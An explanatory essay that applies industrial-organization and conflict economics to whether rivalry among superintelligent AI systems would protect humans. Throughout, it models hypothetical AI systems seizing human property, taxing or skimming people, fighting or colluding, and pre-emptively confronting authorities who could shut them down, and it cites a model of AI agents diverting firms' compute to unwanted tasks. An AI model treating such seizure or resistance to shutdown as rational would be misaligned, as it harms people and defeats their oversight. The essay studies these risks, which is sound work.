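# Market Competition Without Enforced Property Rights: Would Rivalry Between AI Systems Protect Humans?

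## What competition between sellers assumes

Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies how the number and conduct of firms affect prices and buyers. Much of it builds on the observation that a lone seller can charge as much as the buyer will bear, while rival sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of making the good. Some people expect rivalry between powerful AI systems to protect humans in the same way. They reason that if several systems compete for human customers, any system that treats people badly will lose them to another.

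Economists worked out that result for a world where a government enforces contracts, bans theft and, more recently, prosecutes cartels (groups of sellers who agree on prices). AI systems stronger than any human government might not be subject to such enforcement, so it matters which of these three protections the buyer's gain depends on.

### Two sellers and one buyer

Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and each of two sellers can make it for 4. A sale creates 6 of value, and the price determines how the buyer and seller split it. With only one seller, the seller charges 10 and the buyer gains nothing. With two sellers, a price of 10 can't last, because the rival offers 9 and takes the sale. The first seller then offers 8, and so on down to 4, below which either would lose money. The buyer pays 4 and gains 6.

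The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this argument in 1883, and surprisingly, it needs only two sellers. In a textbook chapter from Macmillan, two stores sell the same games console, which costs each of them $150, and the price falls to $150, just as it would with many stores. The result depends on strict conditions, which Machado lists in the lecture slides *Modelo de Bertrand*: the goods are identical, the costs are equal, the sellers set prices at the same moment, and either one could serve the whole market. A rival with higher costs protects the buyer less. If the second seller's cost were 7 instead of 4, the first could win every sale at just under 7, and the buyer would gain only about 3.

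The buyer in this story has two protections. The first is the ability to refuse. Even a monopolist can't charge 11, because the buyer would keep the money. The second is a rival, which gives the buyer another seller to buy from and raises the buyer's gain from 0 to 6. This second protection depends on the first, because the rival's offer is worthless to a buyer who can't turn the first seller down.

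An exchange is a transfer that both sides accept and either could refuse. Appropriation is getting a thing by force, threat or theft. The distinction is as old as the formal theory of markets. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) quote the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 divided self-interested action into "war", which goes ahead without the consent of the people it affects, and "contract", which has their consent. They argue that economists then built a century of theory on contract and left out war. That theory assumes that property rights are enforced perfectly and at no cost, an assumption economists seldom state.

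### When nobody enforces contracts

If courts stopped enforcing contracts but the rest of the law stayed in place, a seller could take the buyer's advance payment of 4 and deliver nothing.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when sellers would keep their word anyway. The only punishment in their model is lost custom: if a seller cheats one customer, all customers hear of it and none of them comes back. One might expect that to be enough, but at the competitive price it isn't. A seller who charges 4 for a good that costs 4 earns nothing from honest trade and so has nothing to lose, while cheating brings in 4 at once. Every seller would cheat, buyers foresee this, and no sale takes place. The 6 goes to nobody. (In Klein and Leffler's own version the seller passes off a poor good as a fine one, and the market shrinks to poor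 goods at a low price.)

The remedy is a price above cost. Write δ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values a gain next period against the same gain now. At price p an honest seller earns p − 4 in every period, which is worth (p − 4)/(1 − δ) in total, while a cheat collects p once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays when

p ≥ 4/δ.

With an interest rate of 5 percent per period, δ is about 0.95 and the price has to be 4.2, so the buyer still gains 5.8. With δ at 0.5, the price has to be 8 and the buyer gains 2. Below 0.4, the price would have to exceed 10, and trade stops. Rivals can't push the price back down to 4, because a buyer who understands the sellers' position will expect anyone charging less than 4/δ to cheat. Klein and Leffler argue that sellers instead compete by spending the extra margin on advertising and on equipment that has no value outside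 the firm. This spending reassures buyers because a seller who cheated would lose the investment.

This works only if buyers know whom they bought from and talk to each other. Klein and Leffler note that the necessary price rises if news spreads slowly, customers forget or new customers keep arriving. They also assume that a seller who cheats cannot reopen in the same trade under a new name, which may not hold for software. Still, reputation does much of what courts do, even where courts exist. Klein and Leffler cite Stewart Macaulay's 1963 research as sketchy evidence that firms very rarely rely on formal contracts or threaten each other with legal sanctions.

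But Klein and Leffler still assume that the government protects property well enough for consumers to choose whom they deal with, and that consumers must pay for what they receive. A buyer may pay with a cheque that bounces, and a firm may ship shoddy goods, but neither can rob the other. They concede that the line between fraud and theft is hard to draw in practice. Their result is about fraud, because losing a customer punishes a seller only if the seller can't take the customer's money anyway.

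### When nobody polices cartels

If contracts are enforced again but there is no cartel law, the two sellers can agree to charge 10 and draw lots for the sale, so that each earns 3 per period on average and the buyer gains nothing. Each is tempted to charge 9.99, which would win the sale for certain and earn almost 6 that period. If undercutting ends the agreement for good, the price returns to 4 and profits fall to zero. Keeping to the agreement is therefore worthwhile when 3/(1 − δ) is at least 6, which requires a discount factor δ of at least one half. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten sellers.

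Sellers' patience therefore protects the buyer from fraud but also makes collusion easier. At a discount factor of 0.95, sellers are patient enough to deliver honestly at a price of 4.2 without a court, and also patient enough to hold the price at 10. Theory doesn't determine which outcome the buyer will get. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reach the same conclusion about collusion in general and treat it as an empirical question.

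Price competition is much older than competition law, and its history is fairly favorable to buyers. Collins (2013) recounts in *Trusts and the Origins of Antitrust Legislation* that thirteen American states and the federal government passed the country's first antitrust statutes between 1888 and 1890, after two decades in which railways and the telegraph had put distant firms in competition with one another. Prices fell so far that producers complained of "ruinous" competition. Many tried to form cartels, which were neither crimes nor torts. But courts generally refused to enforce agreements whose main purpose was to suppress competition, so members could cut their prices without being sued, which often broke up the cartel.

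Some sellers prevented defection by combining. Six telegraph companies divided the eastern half of the United States among themselves in 1857, and by 1866 they had merged into one, Western Union. From the early 1880s, Standard Oil and others used the trust, a legal form that put rival firms under common control. Cartel law matters most against combinations like these, whose members can no longer defect.

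Levenstein and Suslow's survey of cartel studies shows roughly how long unenforceable agreements last. It includes international cartels from before most countries had competition law, whose members could meet openly and penalize each other but had no court to turn to. Across the studies, the average cartel lived about five years. Many collapsed within a year and a few lasted for decades; the De Beers diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown. The samples aren't random, since prosecutors picked many of the cases, and a cartel can exist formally long after it has stopped raising prices. Cheating sometimes ends cartels, but more often they fail because outsiders enter the market or members can't agree on new terms when conditions change. Antitrust enforcement does shorten their lives. In a later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow estimated that international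 cartels became significantly more likely to end, from any cause, once authorities stepped up enforcement after 1995.

So a buyer without cartel law gains somewhere between 0 and 6, and often gets the 6 back after some years. That recovery depends on sellers not using violence against each other. Outsiders can enter only if the incumbents don't burn down their premises, and a cartel member can defect only if the others don't attack it.

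### When nobody stops theft

Suppose the buyer arrives with 10 in cash. After an ordinary purchase at a price of 4, the buyer has 6 in cash and a good worth 10. Without contracts or without cartel law, the worst lasting outcome is that the buyer goes home with the original 10, perhaps minus one payment lost to a cheat. But if a seller may take the cash, the buyer leaves with nothing, even after refusing to buy, and the seller gains 10, less the cost of the robbery, without making anything.

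The seller might instead attack the other seller. With one seller left, the price rises to 10, and the buyer loses the gain of 6 without being attacked. Both sides still consent to every sale, so someone looking only at the buyer's dealings would see a monopoly but not the attack that created it.

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) takes the standard model of an exchange economy and replaces the list of who owns what at the start with a ranking of who is stronger than whom. A stronger party can take anything a weaker one has. The economy settles when nobody wants anything that a weaker party holds, and several standard results about competitive markets carry over. This should worry anyone who finds those results reassuring, because an allocation can be orderly, and even efficient in the economist's sense that no one could gain without someone else losing, while the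 weakest party gets only what the others had no use for.

The three supports are therefore not equally necessary. Reputation can stand in for contract enforcement at a modest price if sellers are patient, and the sellers' own quarrels often stand in for cartel law. Both substitutes work through the buyer's freedom to walk away with the money still in hand, and the ban on theft is what secures that freedom. Klein and Leffler describe a long tradition, going back to Thomas Hobbes, on which exchange is impossible unless some third party punishes both stealing and reneging. Their own model shows that the tradition was too gloomy about reneging and leaves stealing where it was. (Whether strong parties might respect property with no state above them is a separate question.)

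### Customers, owners and bystanders

In the example, the human is a customer. Among rival AI systems, humans could also own things the systems want, such as land or energy, or be bystanders on ground the systems are fighting over, and one person could be in all three positions.

The market comparison works well for humans as customers if the AI systems have a use for something humans can withhold. A system with no use for human money or work loses nothing when a customer leaves.

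The comparison holds for owners only while someone protects ownership. Suppose a human owns a plot worth 4 to them and 10 to each of two AI systems. If the systems have to buy it, they bid against each other up to 10 and the owner gains 6, the reverse of the seller example. If they can seize it, they compete by force instead. Skaperdas and Vaidya model such a struggle between two groups that make up a whole country. Some of the land is secure and the rest is open to capture, and each group's share of the open land equals its share of the guns. When a world market sets the price of the land's output, each group spends a quarter of the contested output's value on arms, so half of that value is wasted. On the same terms, the two AI systems would each spend 2.5 fighting over the plot, and the formula has no term for the original owner.

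An owner with secure title normally benefits when the property becomes more valuable. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, however, a higher price for the land's output leads to more arming. Over some range of prices, the country does worse by exporting that output than it would with closed borders.

A price war does not harm bystanders, but a shooting war can ruin or kill them. Skaperdas and Vaidya collect estimates for civil wars, which more than 70 countries have had since 1945. The wars have a median length of about seven years and have killed at least 16 million people. Effi Benmelech and Joao Monteiro, whose work they cite, estimate that a country in civil war loses about 20 percent of output over the decade after the fighting starts. Countries can recover, and the most heavily bombed districts of Vietnam had caught up with the others within about 25 years, but recovery depended on governments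 that still worked. Human armies fought all of these wars, and such armies need food and recruits from the people around them. AI systems might need neither, and the economics of price competition gives no basis for predicting how they would treat people who are merely in the way.

People disagree about what follows from all this for humans living among rival AI systems:

- Some expect the systems to take rather than buy, because for a party stronger than any government force may be cheaper than payment.
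- Others think that rivalry would protect humans even without a state, since each system has reasons to keep its competitors from seizing people and what they produce.
- Others again expect AI systems to keep property rules for their own sake, as a way to avoid fighting each other, and hope that the same rules would cover humans.
- And some would rather face one coercer (anyone who collects payment or goods under threat) than several, on the ground that a single secure ruler has a stake in what its subjects will produce next year.

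## The view that rival AI systems would take rather than buy

Some people think that rivalry between AI systems would not benefit humans, because a system strong enough to take what it wants has no reason to bid for it. The usual reply from economics is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates comparative advantage with a master weaver and an apprentice. The master winds bobbins faster, but the workshop makes more cloth if the apprentice winds them while the master weaves. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same reasoning to argue that humans can specialize and trade with AIs because they are far from perfect substitutes for them. It concludes that humans can therefore avoid what happened to horses,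 whose numbers fell once engines could do their work.

### What the gains from trade are measured against

David Ricardo gave the standard example in 1817. England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Making one unit of each at home takes England 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, each country gets the same goods for less work. England spends 200 hours and Portugal 160, so Portugal saves 10 hours even though it needs less work than England to make either good.

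Ricardo compares trade with what each country could produce alone. In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Sherrinford asks what happens if the dictator of England conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. The dictator should still divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but how well the Portuguese live depends on what the dictator wants. In Ricardo's example, a party that dislikes the terms can fall back on its own production, but Sherrinford writes that after conquest the fallback is death.

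Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, made a similar argument in a 2024 essay that Sherrinford's post quotes and partly corrects. He wrote that the law of comparative advantage doesn't imply that Europeans arriving on a new continent do best by trading with the inhabitants and letting them keep their land. The land might be worth more to the newcomers than any work the inhabitants could do for them.

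Yudkowsky's main example is sunlight. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligent system that wanted to collect all of the Sun's output would give up very little by leaving Earth lit, about what $77 is to a man with $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that it would take the light anyway, just as a billionaire doesn't give away $77 for a purpose that doesn't interest him. Humans could buy their sunlight only if they could use it to make something the system valued more than what the system could make with the same light, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

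This view requires at least one system that wants nearly everything. Yudkowsky thinks competition among AI developers makes such a system likely, because a relentless system earns more than an easygoing one that stops when it has enough, and if one company declined to build the relentless kind, another would.

Sherrinford agrees with the conclusion but thinks Yudkowsky's wording could mislead. Comparative advantage never applied to horses, rather than failing them, because a horse can't opt out of dealing with its owner. Gains from trade require that specialization raise total output and that each party own itself, in the sense that it can choose to be left alone. A superintelligence that can force people to work or take their resources removes that choice.

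Even where both conditions hold, the pay may be poor. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory tells you who should do which task to maximize output, but not whether anyone earns enough to eat. On this point, the optimistic essay on labor relies instead on the premise that "we control the abundant wealth that AI automation will create." Humans may well be fine if they do control it, but Yudkowsky's side doubts that they could keep it.

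### The arithmetic of buying and taking

Suppose a human owns something worth V to an AI system and will sell it for a price p. Buying gives the system V − p. Taking gives it

qV − F − L,

where q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, F is the cost of the force used, and L is the value of future trade the system loses, plus any retaliation it suffers.

If V is 100, p is 60, q is 0.9 and F is 10, buying is worth 100 − 60 = 40. When L is 20, taking is worth 90 − 10 − 20 = 60, so the system takes. When L is 50, taking is worth only 30, so it buys.

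Taking beats buying whenever

p > (1 − q)V + F + L.

The right-hand side is therefore a ceiling on what the human can charge. In the example it equals 20 + L, so if L is 20, the human could avoid a seizure by asking a little under 40. But an owner who values their home at 60 would lose 21 by selling it for 39, and would do so only under threat, so the sale is still appropriation even though the owner is paid. If a system is certain to succeed, at no cost and with nothing to lose afterwards, the ceiling is zero. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue more generally that once parties can use force, prices depend on relative power as well as on tastes and technology.

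In the previous section, two AI systems bid for a plot until the owner collected its full value. Here, with L at 50, a bidder will pay up to 70 and would rather take the plot than pay more. Adding bidders doesn't raise that limit. Competition between buyers helps the owner by driving the price up, but a higher price makes robbery more attractive.

Nobody yet knows how high the ceiling would be for real AI systems, but we can see what it would depend on.

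The chance of success, q, depends on the gap in strength. Humans can keep q low if they control the power supply and hardware that a system runs on, but they can't do much if the system has already copied itself elsewhere.

**The cost of force, F,** probably differs a lot between kinds of property. Once a system has found a way into one type of computer, breaking into another of the same type takes little effort, so money and data seem easy to steal. Taking a field or a power station requires machines on the ground. People seem more likely to take property by force when doing so is easier. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study by Caselli and colleagues, which found that conflict is three times as likely when only one of two countries has oil and the oil lies very near the border as when neither country has any.

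**The losses afterwards, L,** are large if humans go on making something the system can't make or get elsewhere. Labor is the obvious candidate, since it is harder to seize than land. But Sherrinford notes that a conqueror sometimes takes both, and that people whose labor the conqueror can't command may die. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Comparative advantage and AI* thinks it would probably take a superintelligence less time and effort to kill humans, or deprive them of resources, than to get useful thinking out of them. That is a guess, but negotiating with people who think far more slowly than the system does could plausibly waste its time. L also includes losses from retaliation, which requires someone both able and willing to punish the system.

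### A rival who might take first

A second AI system could lead the first to take rather than buy, even without interacting with it. In the earlier case where L is 50, the first system prefers to buy. Suppose all of L is future trade with this human, and there is a chance r that the rival robs the human first. Holding back then preserves only 50(1 − r) of that trade on average, so taking is worth 80 − 50(1 − r). This exceeds the 40 from buying once r is above 0.2.

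A risk that recurs every period reduces the value of future trade more than a one-time risk does. At a discount factor of 0.95, trade that yields 1 in every later period is worth 19 today. If there is a one-in-five chance each period that the rival ends the trade for good, the effective discount factor drops to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the same trade is worth about 3.2. An otherwise patient system would then treat future trade as an impatient one does.

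Neither system has to want this. Both might prefer a world in which both keep buying, and each might still take because it expects the other to. (A rival can also raise L, by defending the human so as to keep the property out of its competitor's hands, and some people think this would be protection enough.)

### What the rivals spend on force

If several systems try to take the same thing, they also have to deal with each other. Economists have studied this situation in earnest since around 1990, largely following Jack Hirshleifer, who argued that people make a living in two ways, by producing things and by taking what others have produced. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys the resulting models. The basic tool in these models is the contest, in which each side's share depends on how much it spends on force relative to its rivals.

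Say n rivals fight over a prize worth R. In the simplest version, a rival that spends G while the others together spend S gets the fraction G/(G + S) of the prize. One can also read the fraction as its chance of winning the whole thing, which comes to the same if the rival is indifferent to risk. Its gain is

R × G/(G + S) − G.

An extra unit of spending raises the fraction by S/(G + S)², so the rival keeps spending until R × S/(G + S)² equals 1. If all the rivals are equal, they all spend the same amount, and S is (n − 1)G. Substituting this in gives

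G = R(n − 1)/n²

for each rival, and R(n − 1)/n for all of them together. For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals would do better to spend nothing on weapons and split the prize of 100 evenly. But against an unarmed opponent almost any weapon wins the whole prize, so neither can safely stay unarmed. If one rival cut its spending from 25 to 15 while the other stayed at 25, it would win 37.5 percent of the prize and net 22.5, less than the 25 it would net by not cutting.

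When sellers compete, the profits they lose go to the buyer. In the earlier example, when the second seller drove the price from 10 to 4, the customer got the 6 that the first seller gave up. In a contest, the rivals spend the profit on weapons instead. Ten armed rivals net almost nothing, just as ten competing shops do, so anyone who looked only at the rivals' accounts could mistake one situation for the other.

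The figure of 90 percent comes from an assumed formula for how spending on arms translates into winning, and in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of that relationship. They allow for different kinds of fighting by raising each side's spending to a power m, which measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. For two rivals and m no greater than 1, the waste is m/2 of the prize, so they waste a tenth of it at m = 0.2, compared with half at m = 1.

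States spend far less on their militaries than the simple formula would suggest if all output could be seized. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3 percent of world output. Presumably most output isn't open to capture, because governments protect it at home and borders mostly hold. Losses from conflict are much larger where protection is weak. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite Blomberg and Hess, who estimated that conflict cost countries on average 8 percent of consumption over thirty years, and about half of consumption in many low-income countries. Those estimates include destruction and lost growth, so they don't test the formula, but they suggest that losses this large are possible.

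Nobody has measured m for AI systems. If a slight edge in speed or computing power decided a clash between them, both m and the waste would be high.

Some results from this literature are more encouraging for the weaker party. Suppose everything that two parties produce is open to capture, one has resources of 120 and the other 80, and m is 1. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each puts 50 into arms. They produce 70 and 30 and split the total evenly, so each ends up with 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power: the poorer side has less to lose by neglecting production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into arms. Humans facing a richer AI system might hope for something similar. However, the split is equal only if the poorer side has at least a third of the richer side's resources and a unit of spending buys both sides the same amount of force.

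The other result, from Skaperdas's *Anarchy* (2005), is that the party less productive at useful work tends to arm more, because it gives up less by doing so. Here comparative advantage determines who does the fighting. A very productive AI system would gain more from working than from robbing people, and I think this is the best argument against the pessimists that can be drawn from their own models.

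It assumes, though, that both sides are equally good at making weapons. If the system's lead in weapons is as large as its lead in everything else, the effect disappears.

### When unarmed peace can last

The contest formula rules out peace because it assumes that a party with any weapons takes everything from a party with none. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas 1992) showed that peace is possible under other assumptions, even between parties that meet only once. In its model, two parties each divide their effort between arms and a joint product, and their relative arms determine how they split the product. If neither arms, each gets half.

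Write k for the rate at which arming raises a party's share, starting from no arms. A party that begins to arm gains k times the whole product, and loses half of what the diverted effort would have added to it. If the two parties' contributions at the margin add up to the whole product, neither wants to arm as long as each contributes a fraction of at least

2k.

When k is 0.1, each party has to contribute at least 20 percent. Peace without property rights therefore needs weapons that have little effect when used in small amounts, and parties whose contributions aren't too unequal.

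Both conditions look doubtful between humans and much stronger AI systems. If humans contributed 5 percent, they would do better by arming unless their k was below 0.025. A system that contributed the other 95 percent would have a lot to lose from a fight, but it would also arm if its weapons were good enough (a k above 0.475). Skaperdas also found that one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate, so humans could still fare badly under this kind of peace.

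Later work adds further conditions. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) finds that unarmed peace depends on how destructive war is, how secure output is and how the parties' initial resources compare. It also finds that handing over some resources in advance can improve the prospects for peace, even if the recipient promises nothing. *The Costs of Conflict* finds that cooperation is more likely when destruction grows with the amount of arms.

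Armed peace may be less stable than it looks. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) finds that a system without a ruler lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise it dissolves into disorder or a hierarchy. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) treats the rivals as groups whose members have to be induced to fight, and finds stability even when fighting is highly decisive. Hirshleifer's model might fit better if each rival consists of many copies of one AI system with the same goal, because such a group could have less trouble with shirkers than a human army does.

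Patience kept sellers honest in the previous section, but it can also make war more attractive. Skaperdas's 2005 chapter has an example with two states, 100 units of output in each of two periods, and 20 units that each state must spend on arms per period. If they split the output, each nets 30 per period. A war in the first period destroys 20 units, so each state, with an even chance of winning, can expect only 20 from that period. But the winner eliminates the loser and gets all 100 units in the second period, with no need for arms. With a discount factor of δ, war is worth 20 + 50δ and settlement 30 + 30δ, so both sides prefer war once δ is above one half. An AI system that expected to be around for a long time could easily be that patient.

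The human owner's position hardly depends on which of these models is right. If two systems avoid fighting over a plot worth 10, they can split it and keep 5 each, instead of the 2.5 each that a contest would leave them. The owner loses the plot in both cases, although splitting it avoids a battle there.

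## The view that rivalry protects humans even without a state

In the struggles over land described so far, the human owner neither leaves nor stops producing. Henry Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, gives humans both options in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. His AI system gives no weight to human welfare, wants as many resources as it can get and, in three of his four games, is too strong for any government to punish. He argues that it would probably still let people keep something, because those who can leave will go to a rival, and those who can't will produce less once they have lost everything.

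Economists have published little in response. Tyler Cowen, in a 2025 Marginal Revolution post with the same title as the paper, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, credited Thompson with the kind of serious model that people who predict AI doom have mostly failed to supply. He added that the point was to build a literature, not to treat any one paper as final.

Thompson's running example is a system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, and humans own the zinc.

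### When humans can punish the system

In the first game, the system either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans can accept the loss or pay to punish the system, for instance by cutting off its electricity, computing power or internet access.

Suppose the theft costs the humans 5, while punishing the system and getting the zinc back costs them 3. They would punish the theft, and the system, expecting this, buys the zinc instead. If punishment cost 7, they would tolerate the theft, and the system would steal. A government may therefore be strong enough to punish theft and still not deter it. Thompson compares this to ordinary crime, some of which societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much.

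The humans in this game act only after a theft, so the system never has a reason to strike first. The 2026 paper *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* drops that restriction and lets both the system and the human authorities choose whether to attack. Either peace or war is stable if both sides expect it. The system gains more from confrontation if it expects humans to attack soon, so their power to shut it down could provoke the confrontation that power is meant to deter.

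### Rivals and the option to leave

Thompson then assumes that punishment doesn't work, so an AI system that met the humans only once would steal everything. He adds other AI systems of equal strength nearby. Each can take what it likes from the humans in its own area but can't take anything from the other systems. The parties meet again every period, and humans can move part of their zinc production into a rival's area. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

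The local system can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking less so that people stay. It gets S from full theft, T from skimming, and s in each period after people have fled. Thompson doesn't assign numbers to these, but as an example, S could be 10, T 6 and s 2. He assumes that buying earns the system less than any of these, so it never buys.

The humans leave for good after the first full theft. If the system's discount factor is δ, skimming forever is worth

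T/(1 − δ),

and stealing once and then living off what remains is worth

S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, skimming is at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With these numbers the threshold discount factor is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A system that steals gains 4 now and loses 4 in every later period, so it holds back only if the discounted later losses add up to at least 4. At a discount factor of 0.6, skimming is worth 6/0.4 = 15 and stealing is worth 10 + 3 = 13, so the system skims. At 0.4, skimming is worth 10 and stealing about 11.3, so it steals.

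The threshold depends on how much people can take with them. If they could move everything, s would be 0 and the threshold would fall to 0.4. If enough stayed behind to give the system 4 a period, the threshold would rise to about 0.67. Factories and mines are hard to move, so a system that depends on them loses less when people leave than one that depends on skilled workers.

Humans also have to want to leave. Thompson shows that leaving a thief is worthwhile whenever humans would lose less per period with a rival. He doesn't include a loss from the move itself, but one can be added to the model. Suppose humans lose 10 per period if they stay and 7 per period after they move, and their discount factor is 0.9. Saving 3 in every later period is worth 27 today, so they would leave as long as they lost less than 27 from the move itself.

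### One system and nowhere to go

In the third game, people can't leave, perhaps because there is only one strong system or because several have agreed not to take each other's refugees. The system has what Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in its subjects' output because it will tax that output again. If it takes everything, people have no reason to produce much in future, and its income falls to s. If it taxes moderately, it collects T every period.

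The algebra doesn't change. The system taxes instead of stealing when δ is at least (S − T)/(S − s), exactly as before. If the humans lose 6 per period under either skimming or taxation, they fare as follows:

| | Patient system (δ = 0.6) | Impatient system (δ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, and humans can leave | Lose 6 every period | Lose 10 once, then 7 every period |
| One system, and humans can't leave | Lose 6 every period | Lose 10 every period |

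Rivalry makes no difference in the column for patient systems. Thompson says that human welfare gets worse with each extension of the model, but his payoffs don't show this for a patient system. He expects the systems to be patient because a digital system, unlike a human, has no natural lifespan and can run again from a backup, so most of its existence lies in the future.

That argument may overestimate how patient the systems would be. How much a system cares about next year's zinc depends on whether it expects to control that zinc, so a system that expects its developer to replace it, or a rival to push it out, could be impatient no matter how long its files survive.

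Thompson might reply that the same formula applies to a monopolist and to a system with rivals, but that the numbers in it may differ. People who can't leave still have to work to eat, so a monopolist might keep collecting 4 per period after robbing them, while a system with rivals would collect 2. The monopolist's threshold would then be 0.67, and at a discount factor of 0.6 it would steal while the system with rivals skimmed.

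Rivals might also reduce T. Every person who moves in adds to what a system can skim, so each has a reason to undercut the others, as sellers do. The restraint condition limits how far they can go, however. Rearranged, it reads

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs.

At a discount factor of 0.6, a system that takes less than 5.2 per period would do better to steal everything. At 0.9, the minimum is 2.8. Klein and Leffler's honest sellers needed a price above cost for the same reason. People choosing where to live should therefore distrust a system that promises to take less than the minimum. But if the systems are very patient and moving is easy, competition could reduce the human loss from 6 to about 3. Thompson's model leaves out this benefit because its payoffs are fixed.

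### Why a rival would take less

The top right and bottom right cells of the table differ because the rival takes 7 instead of 10. Thompson doesn't derive this difference. In a footnote, he says a rival would take less if it needs less zinc, is more benevolent, or has a comparative advantage in stealing.

Suppose instead that the rival is identical to the local system. If the local system steals because its discount factor is 0.4, the rival has the same discount factor and will rob humans who flee to it as soon as they arrive, so fleeing gains them nothing. Rivalry changes the outcome only in the impatient column, so the protection depends on the systems being different from each other.

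Some rivals might well be patient, since different developers build AI systems for different purposes, and people need only one decent refuge. If each of eight rivals independently had a one in four chance of being patient, the chance that at least one was patient would be about 90 percent. But systems with similar training wouldn't be independent, and copies of one model would count as a single system. People would also need to know which rival was patient before they moved, and an impatient system could behave well until enough people had arrived.

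*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that several controllers are always better than one. In its model, AI agents inside ordinary firms can divert some of a firm's computing power to tasks that its human owners don't want. The agents care partly about profit, and wages limit how much they divert. When agents divert a lot, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and useful work becomes more profitable at the margin.

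But in Pinter's model diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. An agent that expects this loss sees less value in useful work and diverts more, so the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. If one controller runs many firms' agents, diversion may rise or fall. The controller gains from the lower wages that diversion causes, but unlike a single agent it also considers the added risk to its other firms.

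Human owners still hold the property in Pinter's model, so it doesn't test Thompson's claim directly. It does suggest that expectations could matter among rival thieves, because a system that expects the others to ruin human production soon has little reason to preserve it.

### Rivals that fight, pursue or collude

Thompson's systems never fight, because equal strength keeps each from taking what the others hold. In the contest models of the previous section, equal rivals armed against each other anyway. Productive humans would be a similar prize, and the systems' patience, which protects humans, could make war more attractive, as it did for the two states in Skaperdas's example.

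*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, warns that intense conflict between such systems could make Earth uninhabitable for humans. Even a risk of losing territory weakens a system's restraint. If the system with a discount factor of 0.6 faces a one in five chance each period that a rival will seize its area for good, its effective discount factor falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That is just below the threshold of 0.5, so it steals.

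Thompson does not answer this in his paper, but his logic suggests an answer. A system that gets its income from the people in its area loses income if a rival harms them, so it has reason to defend them. A rival that hopes to tax them also has reason not to kill them. These incentives protect people less well if a rival attacks them to cut off the income that pays for its enemy's weapons.

Thompson also assumes that people can get away. He borrowed his fourth game from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of armed traders in Africa, which doubts that a boycott will usually restrain the strong. Leeson argues that refusing to deal with a violent party works if the weak can move and the strong can't, but if it's the other way round, the strong will come back and rob again. Software can copy itself to another continent much faster than a family can move house, so humans are closer to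 the second case. Thompson rules out such pursuit by assuming that each system has its own area. In practice, the system people move to must be willing and able to keep the old one out.

The rivals could also agree to block exit. The LessWrong essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of the Scramble for Africa, in which European states negotiated the division of African territory and then extracted its labor and resources. Patience would make such deals easier to keep, as it did for the cartels in the first section.

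Thompson accepts that collusion removes the exit, and he treats colluding systems as a single monopolist. With his numbers, collusion leaves the humans no worse off if the systems are patient, because the humans lose 6 per period with or without it. If competition would have reduced the take to 3, collusion makes them lose 3 more per period. New entrants often break up human cartels, but colluding AI systems might keep them out by force.

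### Whether human output is worth keeping

Restraint benefits a system only if people are worth more to it than whatever would replace them. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that they are, since a system that could make zinc more cheaply than any human might still prefer to spend its processing time on interstellar engineering and leave zinc production to humans.

But humans also occupy land and use energy. Suppose the system could clear them away and earn R per period by using those resources itself. If R is larger than s, it takes the place of s in the condition, which becomes

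δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − R).

When R is 5, the system needs a discount factor of 0.8 to hold back. When R reaches 6, equal to the skim, no system is patient enough. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail. When R is 6, patience protects no one, and exit also fails if the rivals make the same calculation.

Yudkowsky makes this objection in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using the example of Europeans arriving on a new continent.

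R may start low, because a new system might lack the machines to work the land itself, and clearing people off would take resources even once it had them. That would protect humans only until the system had built the machines.

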